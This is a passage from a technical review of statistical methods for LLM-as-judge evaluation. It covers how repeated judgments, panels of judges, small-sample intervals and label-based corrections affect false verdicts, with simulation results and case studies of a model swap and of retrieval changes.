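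The large gain from repetition is partly due to the scoring rule, which counted ties as wrong. With one judgment per answer, 353 examples ended in a tie, compared with 77 with eight. If every tie was between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties with a coin toss would have added about 10 points to the one-judgment result and 2 points to the eight-judgment result, reducing the gain from 9.8 points to about 2. This is an extreme case, but a team that scores pass/fail will probably see a gain closer to 2 points. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, collected nine LLM judgments for each criterion. One judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time on average, and the majority of nine agreed about 91% of the time.

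The criterion added 2.1 points even with eight judgments, which suggests it corrected some of the judge's fixed errors. Showing the judge a scored example improved a single judgment by up to 2 points but added almost nothing with eight. An explicit criterion costs little, so it makes sense to try one before paying for repeated judgments. But a prompt that helps one judge may not help another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy explained 1.2%, and the interaction between the two explained 5.6%.

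The accuracy of a single judgment stayed between 71% and 73% from temperature 0 to 1. Averaging eight judgments raised accuracy by 4.6 points at temperature 0 and 9.8 at temperature 1, though part of the larger gain may come from more varied scores breaking more ties. A team that judges each answer once can use temperature 0 for repeatability, while one that averages several judgments has reason to try a higher temperature.

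Repetition also didn't make the small judge fully agree with the large one. Lail compared GPT-5.4 mini's choices with those GPT-5.4 made from eight judgments per answer. The two matched on 65% of examples when the mini model judged each answer once and on 79% when it judged each answer eight times. By then, agreement had nearly stopped rising. Lail concludes that the two models systematically disagree on about a fifth of the examples.

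### Panels of different judges

Since judges have different fixed errors, a panel might cancel some of them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that scores varied about 13 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, and recommends adding different judges instead of more repeats.

The benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations fits a story. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took their majority as the truth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

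k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% on the three datasets, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. People disagree on many of these items, so the judges may be more independent on clearer questions. Kohli could identify the best judge only because the labels were available, so a team without labels might still choose a panel to avoid relying on a poor judge. A team with a validation set can find the best single judge and use it.

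A panel can use the same number of judge calls as a single judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. They tested this on MT-Bench with five models, which both judged and were judged, and five judge calls per question. A single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%. The reference is the panel's average, so the comparison doesn't detect errors that all five judges share.

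The case for rotating judges is weaker in an A/B comparison, because a judge's harshness cancels out of the difference if it affects both versions equally. Rotation helps if judges favour particular versions, as when Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first although the panel ranked it last. If the documentation team rotates judges, the same judge should score both versions' answers to a given question, so that differences in strictness still cancel.

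### Judging again or generating again

To choose between a second judgment and a second answer, the team can first score a small set of stored answers twice with the same judge and prompt. For pass/fail verdicts, the judge's noise variance is half the share of verdicts that change. If 4% change, the judge contributes 0.02 of the run variance of 0.10 in the running example, and the assistant contributes the other 0.08.

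A second judgment of the same answer halves only the judge's 0.02, while a new answer with its own judgment halves the whole 0.10. If the number of judge calls is the only limit, new answers are therefore never worse. If generating an answer costs much more than judging it, a second judgment can be the better buy. On a fixed set of test cases, this happens when

cost of generating an answer / cost of one judgment > 2 × assistant variance / judge variance.

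In the example, the threshold is 2 × 0.08/0.02 = 8. A documentation answer probably costs about as much to generate as to judge, so the team should judge each answer once and spend the rest of its budget on new answers.

Measured ratios of answer noise to grading noise vary widely. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of answers from each of three AI systems and graded each set three times, using the majority of three judges. The standard deviation between sets of answers was roughly 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between gradings, and they recommend spending on new answers rather than repeated grading. With their figures, grading each answer twice would be worthwhile only if producing an answer cost more than about 5 to 17 times as much as grading it. On Apple's tool-use benchmark, where the judge seemed to cause about 60%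 of GPT-5.4's variance between runs, the threshold would be only about 1.3 times, and a long agent run could easily cost more than that. Both estimates come from only three repeats, so a team should measure its own ratio.

The team could also judge only the borderline answers twice. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more judge calls to answers whose scores vary more, but its method is designed to reduce the largest error on any single answer. That is useful when a team must decide about individual answers, such as which ones to send to the expert. For the average over 200 questions, noise on a few borderline answers matters much less than errors the judge makes every time.

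## Simulation studies: how often a judged comparison gives a false verdict

When a team compares two real versions, it can rarely check the verdict, because nobody knows the true difference. In a simulation, the researcher sets how good each version is, generates thousands of small test sets, and counts how often a method reaches the wrong conclusion. If the researcher makes the two versions equal, every significant difference the method reports is a false positive.

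Arawjo simulated pass/fail verdicts, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, focusing mainly on test sets of 15 to 100 cases. Some simulations use correct scores, and others use scores from faulty judges. Since artificial data may not resemble real scores, Arawjo also drew small samples from large benchmarks and treated each full benchmark's result as the truth.

### Small test sets without judge error

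A small test set can give a false verdict even when every score is correct. In an example by Arawjo, a small model (Gemma 3 1B) sorted 120 customer-support tickets into categories using eight prompts. The correct categories were known, so no judge was needed. Arawjo treated the results on all 120 tickets as the truth, then drew 5,000 random samples of 20 tickets and checked what a developer would have concluded from each.

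Choosing the prompt with the highest bar on a chart led to a suboptimal choice in 43% of draws. Checking whether error bars of one standard error overlapped was far too cautious, separating prompts only 0.1% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, intervals from the ordinary (percentile) bootstrap contained the true difference 88% of the time. Intervals from the BCa bootstrap, a variant that adjusts for skewed data, contained it only 82% of the time, and the method separated truly tied prompts 12% of the time.

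The intervals Arawjo recommends were reliable, but with 20 tickets they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. No statistical method can choose reliably among eight similar prompts with 20 cases. With 80 tickets, the intervals ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of draws, along with about two of the other seven, and they never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. A team that writes 80 new cases may do somewhat worse, because these 80 came from the same 120 tickets that defined the truth.

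### Intervals and tests for fewer than 100 cases

The textbook 95% interval for a pass rate q on n cases is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). If a version passes 20 of 20 cases, the formula gives 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The bootstrap gives the same result, because every resample of 20 passes contains only passes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small test sets with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 cases, the textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The usual adjustment for groups of related questions also failed on small sets.

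Both studies recommend the Wilson interval for a single pass rate:

[ q + z²/(2n) ± z × √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate compatible with the observed one, and it calculates the expected noise from each candidate true rate instead of the observed rate. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

For a paired difference in pass rates, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss to the data. If the new version repairs g cases and spoils l cases out of n, the interval is

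D ± 1.96 × √{ [ (g + l + 2)/(n + 2) − D² ] / (n + 2) }, with D = (g − l)/(n + 2).

In the documentation example, the rewritten prompt fixed 12 of the 200 answers and broke 6. Even if the expert reads every answer, the interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3 points, so the apparent 3-point gain could be due to chance.

The next table shows how often 95% intervals for a paired pass/fail difference contained the true value.

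| Test cases | Bootstrap, simulated data | Bonett-Price, simulated data | Bootstrap, benchmark data | Bonett-Price, benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 99.2% | 83.0% | 98.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 98.3% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| 80 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 96.5% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 96.7% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

The bootstrap does badly here because two versions often get the same verdict on nearly every case. If they truly differ on 5% of cases, a sample of 20 contains no differences 36% of the time. The bootstrap interval is then a single point at zero, while the Bonett-Price interval is ±12.6 points. The simulated data also include deliberately extreme scenarios, such as two versions that both pass almost everything. On benchmark data, the percentile bootstrap was accurate from about 80 cases, so Arawjo's advice against using any bootstrap below 100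 is somewhat stricter than this evidence requires. That advice is consistent with Indeed's finding that resampling whole cases works with 200 of them.

An interval that is too narrow doesn't always produce a false winner. In the simulated pass/fail comparisons, the percentile bootstrap showed a difference between equal versions only 2.3% of the time, below the nominal 5%. In most cases where its interval missed the true value, the versions did differ, but by an amount outside the interval.

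With graded scores, the bootstrap interval is too narrow for a different reason, and the error is smaller. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains that resampling understates the spread by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The percentile interval also in effect uses the normal multiplier of 1.96, but a sample of 20 needs 2.09. Together these effects make the interval about 9% too narrow at 20 cases. It misses the true mean on each side 3.6% of the time at 20 cases and 2.8% at 80, instead of the intended 2.5%. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true mean 92.1% of the time at 15 cases and 94.6% at 100.

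Arawjo recommends these methods:

| Scores | Interval for one version | Interval for a paired difference | Test of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Wilson | Bonett-Price | McNemar, mid-p |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Bayesian, with a weak prior | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The logit-t interval converts the mean to log-odds, computes an ordinary t interval there, and converts the endpoints back, which keeps them within the scale. For paired differences, the plain t interval did almost as well.

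The tests give a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions are equal. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the two versions differ and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each case were equally likely to favor either version. The mid-p variant counts the observed split at half weight because the exact test is too conservative on small samples. For 12 repairs and 6 losses, the mid-p variant gives p = 0.17. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses.

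These recommendations are recent. Version 0.2.0 of Arawjo's software package, *evalstats*, still used a smoothed bootstrap by default for graded scores and a Bayesian method for pass/fail comparisons. Other methods did better in the later simulations, so a team using the package should record its version with the other frozen settings.

### Comparing many versions at once

The documentation team has a current version and three proposed ones, which make six pairs. If all four versions are equal and the team tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false winner would be 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% if the tests were independent. With eight versions, which make 28 pairs, it would be 76%. The real figures are lower because the comparisons share test cases and versions, but still well above 5%.

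Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for intervals. With k comparisons, it raises the level of each interval from 95% to 0.95^(1/k). If the intervals were independent, all k would then contain their true values 95% of the time. For six pairs, the level is 99.1% and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.63, which makes each interval about a third wider. If the team decides in advance to compare the three new versions only with the current one, the multiplier is 2.39.

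The correction doesn't fix intervals that were already inaccurate. In the ticket example with 20 cases, at least one of the 28 corrected intervals missed its true difference about 90% of the time with the bootstrap, but 0.6% of the time with Bonett-Price.

Shaffer's procedure adjusts p-values using the fact that the comparisons are logically connected. Four versions make six pairs, so it multiplies the smallest p-value by 6. If the result is below 0.05, it concludes that at least two versions differ, which means at most three pairs can still be tied (three equal versions and one different one). It therefore multiplies the next p-value by only 3, while the simpler Holm procedure would multiply it by 5.

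Romano-Wolf, which Arawjo prefers from 30 cases upwards, resamples the data to estimate how strongly the comparisons are correlated. It compares the largest observed difference, relative to its standard error, with the largest that chance would produce, then removes that pair of versions and repeats. It becomes unreliable when any version has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. For example, a version that passes 95% of 80 cases has only four failures. The choice of method matters little in practice. In the pass/fail simulations, both methods separated the best version from all the others 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the simple Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons.

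### Tests on raw judge scores

In another set of simulations, Arawjo gave the judges faults that earlier studies had documented. Some judges gave longer answers extra credit, avoided the ends of the scale, or were mostly accurate but occasionally very wrong. Others added a fixed amount, from 0.03 to 0.30 standard deviations, to only one version's scores, which is unequal judge error and doesn't cancel out of the difference between versions.

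Arawjo simulated 2,046 scenarios with no true difference, each 200 times. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test, run on raw judge scores, found a false difference about 15% of the time on average, three times the intended rate. After correction with prediction-powered inference, the rates were 5.3% and 4.4%. The 15% depends on the mix of scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how often real comparisons give a false verdict.

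Arawjo repeated the check on four datasets with real judge scores and human labels. The raw error rates rose to 79% for the t-test and 86% for the Wilcoxon test, while the corrected rates stayed at 5.3% and 4.3%. These raw rates are closer to a worst case than to what a team should expect, because a different judge scored each side of the comparison, on the same items. A team would normally use one judge for both versions.

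### Why high agreement can come with more false positives

Teams often check a judge's agreement with experts and then analyse its scores as if the experts had given them. In simulations of this practice with ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate peaked at a weighted kappa of about 0.80 to 0.90, which a common scale labels "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99.

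Agreement with the expert depends mostly on the judge's random errors, while the rate of false verdicts depends on the judge's bias relative to the noise. Suppose the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and two versions are equally good on average, with true differences on individual cases that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge scores the new version 0.1 too high. If its random error on each answer also has a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with the expert is 0.71, and a paired test on 200 cases finds a false difference 16% of the time. If the random error falls to 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.96, but the false-positive rate rises to 58% because there is less noise to obscure the same bias. Adding test cases has a similar effect, and with 1,000 cases the more accurate judge would give a false verdict more than 99% of the time.

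On a 1–5 scale, the risk fell again at the highest correlations, because a judge with almost no random error and a bias of less than half a point usually rounds to the same whole number as the expert. On continuous scores, which aren't rounded, the risk kept rising with the correlation.

A judge that gives only a pass or a fail can't be slightly too generous to an answer, so any bias shows up as wrong calls, which lower kappa. A higher kappa therefore does mean a lower risk of a false verdict, but Arawjo found that a kappa of 0.81 still came with a false-positive rate of about 37% in one setting with strong bias. If half the answers are good, a kappa of 0.81 means that about 9.5% of the judge's calls are wrong. If these errors favour one version by 8 percentage points in total, a comparison with 200 separate cases per version would give a false verdict about 36% of the time.

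### A real improvement missing from the raw scores

Judge bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example with simulated data, a developer adds two dozen plain-writing rules to the prompt of a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. A judge scores the old and new feedback out of 25 for each of 60 interviews. The average raw score changes by −0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to have made no difference.

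The plain version is 1.5 points better, but its feedback is shorter, and Arawjo built the judge to add 1.3 points for each standard deviation of length, which cancels most of the gain. The developer labels both versions' feedback on 15 randomly chosen interviews. The intraclass correlation between the labels and the judge's scores is 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement, despite the judge's length bias. Correcting the estimate with the same labels gives a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

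The developer doesn't need to know that length caused the problem, because the correction works on the difference between the versions.

The example is fairly typical of its set-up. Over 60 random repetitions, the raw gain averaged 0.24 points and the corrected gain 1.46, and the correction changed the verdict in about 63% of repetitions. In the rest, the verdict stayed the same even though the true gain was large, so 15 labels are often too few. In a real test, the expert could also often guess which version wrote an answer after a change of style, a problem the simulation leaves out.

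### A false difference in essay scores

Another example uses real essays, judges and expert ratings. The 860 essays cover four topics and were written by students learning English in the United States. Two trained raters scored every essay. The average score for each topic was between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, and the differences between topics were not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

Arawjo averaged the scores of six models from different providers and checked them against the raters on 30 random essays per topic. The weighted kappa was 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement on the same common scale. But a test on the raw judge scores for any difference between the topics gave p = 0.00019, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The judges had scored one topic 0.15 points too high on average and another 0.06 too low.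 Averaging six judges hadn't removed these small errors, and with this many essays they were enough to make the topics appear to differ.

After correction with the 120 labelled essays, the p-value was 0.31. The correction barely reduced the largest gap between topics, and mainly showed how uncertain that gap was. Subtracting the judge's estimated bias from its scores is therefore not enough, because the bias is estimated from a few labels and treating the adjusted scores as 860 expert ratings ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

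To check that the result didn't depend on which essays had labels, Arawjo drew the labelled sample 300 times. The corrected test found an overall difference in 5.0% of draws. It found both an overall difference and at least one significant pair in 3.7%, the same share as an analysis of the expert labels alone. The correction therefore prevented the false finding, but using only the expert labels would have prevented it too. Because these topics don't clearly differ, the example also can't show whether the judge helps to detect a real difference.

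### What the correction needs from the labels

The test cases for expert labelling must be chosen at random, and for a paired comparison the expert labels every version's answer to each one. When Arawjo simulated non-random labelling, the corrected paired tests still had error rates near 5% on average, but these reached 22% for the t-test and 18% for Wilcoxon in the worst scenarios. Some tests were much less robust, such as the Friedman test, which compares three or more versions by rank and reached 59%.

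The labels also have to be separate from those used for tuning. Arawjo counts even reading a few disagreements and editing the prompt as tuning. If the final check shows the judge is poor, the team can improve it but has to test the new judge on different labels.

Arawjo's package refuses to apply the correction with fewer than 15 labels per version, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. One reason is that PPI++ has to estimate the judge's weight from the same labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show what this costs. For normally distributed scores and an unlimited number of judged answers, estimating the weight from m labels multiplies the variance by (m − 2)/(m − 3). A judge whose correlation with the expert is ρ multiplies it by 1 − ρ². PPI++ is therefore more precise than the labels alone only if

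ρ > 1/√(m − 2).

The required correlation is 0.28 for 15 labels and 0.19 for 30, so a reasonable judge usually meets it. Mani and colleagues also found that the standard intervals tend to be too narrow, because the method picks the weight that minimizes the estimated variance and then treats that weight as known. To correct this, they estimate the weight on one half of the labels, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the results. This raises the required correlation to 1/√(m/2 − 2), or 0.28 with 30 labels.

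Arawjo instead pulls the estimated weight towards a target:

weight used = w × estimated weight + (1 − w) × τ, with w = m/(m + 20).

To find τ, the method resamples the labels 800 times and records the share of resamples in which the estimated weight is at least 0.5. With 30 labels, an estimated weight of 0.58 and τ = 0.70, the weight used is 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.63. Arawjo also adds the weight's uncertainty to the interval. In Arawjo's tests, splitting the labels controlled false positives slightly better when the labels were random, but it gave wider intervals and failed more badly when they weren't. Arawjo's method can lose a few points of power when the judge is very good.

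Neither method can correct an error that doesn't appear in the labelled sample. If a judge is wrong on 5% of answers, there is a 21% chance that it will agree with the expert on all 30 answers in a random sample, and the correction then treats it as perfect. As a precaution, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled answers per version, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects. For pass/fail judges with high agreement, collecting more than 30 labels would be a better safeguard.

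### How many labels the judge is worth

Rewriting the variance formula for PPI++ gives an effective sample size, the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without the judge:

effective labels = m / [ 1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N) ],

where m is the number of labels per version and N is the total number of judged answers per version. With 30 labels, 300 judged answers and ρ² = 0.4, it gives 30/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 47. Judging 3,000 answers would raise that only to 50.

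Arawjo's rules of thumb come from simulations with 1,000 judged cases. At ρ² = 0.4, the judge multiplied the value of the labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the worst setting, so Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. At 0.2, the multiplier fell to 1.06 in the worst setting, and below this level Arawjo advises using the labels alone or improving the judge. These ρ² values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. The simulations also show that the correction is necessary whether or not a judge meets these thresholds.

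In an A/B comparison on the same cases, ρ is the correlation between the judge's difference and the expert's difference on each case, and it can be much lower than the correlation on single answers. The lenient judge from the documentation example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, has ρ² = 0.36 on single answers when 80% are good. For the rewritten prompt, which repaired 12 answers and spoiled 6, ρ² for the differences is only 0.14 if the judge errs independently on the two versions. Most of the changes in its verdicts are then its own mistakes. If the judge repeats its verdict whenever the expert's verdict is unchanged, ρ² rises to 0.51. With expert labels on 30 of the 200 questions, the effective number of labels would be 34 if the errors are independent and 53 if the judge repeats its verdicts. Because the gap is this large, the team has to measure the correlation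 on its own pairs.

Thirty labels are a minimum for a valid correction, but detecting a small gain takes far more. In the same example, 47 effective labels per version would give an interval of about ±8.5 points around a true gain of 3. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 780 effective labels per version. Even with ρ² = 0.4 and unlimited judged answers, the expert would have to label both versions' answers on about 470 cases. The judge helps more when the difference is larger. In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, the corrected paired t-test detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations 48% of the time, compared with 23% for the same labels without the judge.

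### Repeated runs and other gaps

Arawjo's package can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs. It also requires at least 50 judged cases, and the simulations cover means but not medians. When the versions answer different questions, Arawjo has validated the corrected tests but not the intervals for the difference. Like the other corrections, Arawjo's assumes the expert labels are correct.

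The lack of support for repeated runs matters most to the documentation team, which may want five runs per question and can't enter them as separate cases. The team could average the judge's five verdicts on each question and have the expert label all five answers from both versions for a random sample of questions. A sample of 30 questions would require 300 labels.

To reduce labelling, the expert could label one randomly chosen run of each version on each sampled question. The team would compare the expert's verdicts with the judge's on those same runs, then apply the correction to the judge's average over all five runs. The estimate would still be unbiased for a fixed weight, because a random run has the same expected score as the average of all five. Arawjo's simulations don't test how well the interval would perform with only 30 labelled questions.

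## Comparisons checked against known answers: model swaps and retrieval changes

A simulation can't show how judges err on real systems, because the researcher decides how the simulated judge errs. To find out, a researcher can have a judge compare two real systems and check its verdict by other means. An answer key is the strongest check, because it gives the true difference on every question. Fiedler used one to test the swap of one language model for another. A person can also mark a sample of answers without knowing what the judge decided or which system wrote them, as Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) did for several retrieval systems in *VersionRAG*. Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had neither an answer key nor blind human marks. They compared ways of selecting passages and tested whether the judge's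 verdict held under stricter controls, which can expose a weak result but can't show that the judge was right.

### A model swap in which both judges picked the wrong winner

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. The judge saw the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided without the answer key whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B each served as judge. A random third of the 717 biology and 1,290 mathematics questions formed the calibration sample, with the answer key used in place of expert labels.

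The set-up simulates a team that has labels for its current model, Qwen, and wants to test Gemma 3 as a replacement. The shared Rogan-Gladen correction used the labels for Qwen to correct both models' results. PPI++ used labels for both models but on only half of the calibration sample, so the total number of labels was the same. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

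| Estimate | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
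| Rogan-Gladen, own labels, twice as many | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
| PPI++, own labels, same total | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges scored it more than 11 points lower than the other model. The shared correction made this error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times with Gemma 4 31B. A team relying on either result would have confidently rejected an improvement.

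The judges' error rates explain the reversal. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.53 and 0.18. Fiedler's measurements show a larger gap in sensitivity than in specificity, although he points to the low specificity on Gemma 3. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma 3's. In the formula for unequal judge error, Gemma 3's true lead adds 1.8 points to the judged difference, the judge's lower sensitivity on Gemma 3 subtracts 18.5, and its slightly lower specificity adds 1.1. The total is −15.6 points, close to the −12.7 the judge produced on the test questions. The shared correction divides −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gives −33.0.

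Gemma 4 31B also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers. Since two unrelated judges accepted the same share, the cause of the rejections probably lies in the answers. Perhaps a quarter of them contained too little reasoning to judge once the letter was removed, though Fiedler doesn't investigate this. Bias towards the judge's own model family can't explain the rejections, because Gemma 4 31B rejected correct answers from another Gemma model.

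PPI++ got the direction right but overshot by about 9 to 10 points. With such a low J, it gives the judge little weight, so its estimate stays close to the one from the labels alone. Working back from Fiedler's estimates for each model gives Gemma 3 a lead of about 13 points on the calibration third, against 4.8 on the rest, so the labels alone would have overshot too. The calibration sample was unrepresentative by chance, and these judges were too inaccurate to correct for it. Doubling the labels gave estimates of +14.2 and +13.3, with narrower intervals that both excluded the true difference.

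### A near-tie with favourable diagnostics

Fiedler's diagnostics gave a clear warning in biology, where the intervals for ΔJ excluded zero with both judges, but not in mathematics, where both intervals included zero. In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52 with Mistral Large, and 0.64 and 0.67 with Gemma 4 31B. The models were practically tied, but the raw scores and the shared correction both put Qwen significantly ahead with either judge.

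Comparing sensitivity alone would have caught one of the two cases. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6.0 points lower on Gemma 3, with an interval from 2.1 to 9.9. ΔJ adds the difference in specificity, which was much less certain because there were fewer wrong answers, and this made the gap harder to detect. With Gemma 4 31B, the sensitivity gap was 4.1 points and its interval just included zero, so no diagnostic would have warned the team. Fiedler treats J and ΔJ as warning signals, not as a test that a comparison can pass, and the mathematics result supports that.

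He also ran law and engineering questions. In law, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when 33% and 31% were correct. The two errors almost cancelled, and the raw difference of 2.5 points came out next to the true 2.6 by luck. Over the four subjects and two judges, the interval around the raw difference missed the truth in six of eight comparisons. The shared correction also missed in six, and PPI++ with the same number of labels missed in one. (The eight aren't independent, because both judges scored the same answers.)

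In his simulations, Fiedler fixed the true difference at 5 points and varied the judge. With the judge's J at 0.3 on the old version, he raised it in steps on the new one. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Even for a judge of moderate quality, a gap of 0.05 pushed the shared correction's coverage below 95%. Coverage for PPI++ with separate labels stayed near 95% throughout, though the simulated data met all its assumptions, which real data may not.

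Fiedler's checklist asks anyone who publishes a judged comparison to report:

- whether the figures are raw or corrected, and by which estimator
- whether each version had its own labels or one version's labels served for both, and how many there were
- confidence intervals, and which randomness they cover (labels, test cases, repeated judge runs)
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, with intervals
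- ΔJ, with its interval

He also wants baselines and comparisons kept separate, because they need different labels. When the diagnostics look bad, the team should weaken its claim, not search for the estimator that gives the most pleasing result.

### A retrieval change under fixed budgets

A new retrieval method can win a comparison without choosing better passages, because it may give the model more text or lead to longer answers that the judge scores higher. Chacón Sartori and García held the amount of retrieved text constant. For each question, every method chose from the same 100 passages and filled a budget of 2,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an answer of at most 300 tokens.

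The 400 questions are about how findings from different research papers compare. Half are in computer science and half in materials science, and each field has ten combinations of topics with 20 questions per combination. The method under test was a genetic algorithm that searches for a set of passages covering all parts of the question. The main baselines were a greedy method, which takes the passages most similar to the question until the budget is full, and maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which also avoids passages that repeat each other. Claude Opus 4.7 received the two answers in random order and picked the better one.

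| Comparison | Field | Win rate of the new method | p-value, cluster-aware bootstrap | p-value, cluster sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against greedy | Computer science | 57.4% | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| Against greedy | Materials science | 58.9% | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Against MMR | Computer science | 60.1% | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Against MMR | Materials science | 61.7% | 0.020 | 0.023 |

All four results are significant under a binomial test, which treats every question as an independent coin toss. But questions about the same topics may favour the same method, so Chacón Sartori and García made the ten topic combinations the unit of analysis. Their sign-flip test takes each combination's lead over 50% and recomputes the overall result for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of keeping or reversing the ten signs. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as extreme as the observed one. The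 test works with few topic combinations because it lists every possibility. After a correction for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125, only the win over MMR in computer science remained significant.

Clustering explains only part of the drop from four significant results to one, because the significance threshold also became stricter. On about 200 independent questions, two-sided binomial p-values for the four win rates would be roughly 0.05, 0.02, 0.006 and 0.001. Only two of those are below the stricter threshold of 0.0125, so the threshold change accounts for two of the three lost results and clustering for the other.

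The topics themselves hardly differed. Win rates varied between combinations with a standard deviation of about 12 points, and chance alone would give about 11 with 20 coin tosses per combination. Accounting for the clusters raises the standard error only from 3.5 points to 3.8. The 95% interval widens from about ±6.9 points to ±8.6, mostly because ten clusters are too few to estimate the spread precisely, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26. If the documentation team writes its 200 questions from ten chapters of the manual, it faces the same problem, and adding questions from new chapters will help it more than adding questions from the old ones.

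When Chacón Sartori and García kept only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 200 characters of each other, the win rate over the greedy method fell from 57.4% to 50.0% in computer science and from 58.9% to 56.1% in materials science. Chance could explain the fall in computer science, where the matched set has only about 100 pairs and the interval runs from 39.8% to 60.4%, so the result doesn't establish that the judge was rewarding length. Better passages can also give the model more to say, in which case matching on length removes part of the real improvement.

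Expert labels could separate these explanations, but the study has none, and nobody calibrated its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, to experts on these questions. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with Claude on 77% to 87% of pairs and picked the same overall winner in all six comparisons they shared, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias toward long answers. The size of a win also depended on the judge. In computer science, a hybrid of the genetic algorithm and keyword search took 57.0% of wins against plain keyword search according to Claude (p = 0.0007), but 52.0% according to DeepSeek. The p-value doesn't capture this difference because it accounts only for the choice of questions and treats the judge as fixed.

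### Answers checked by hand

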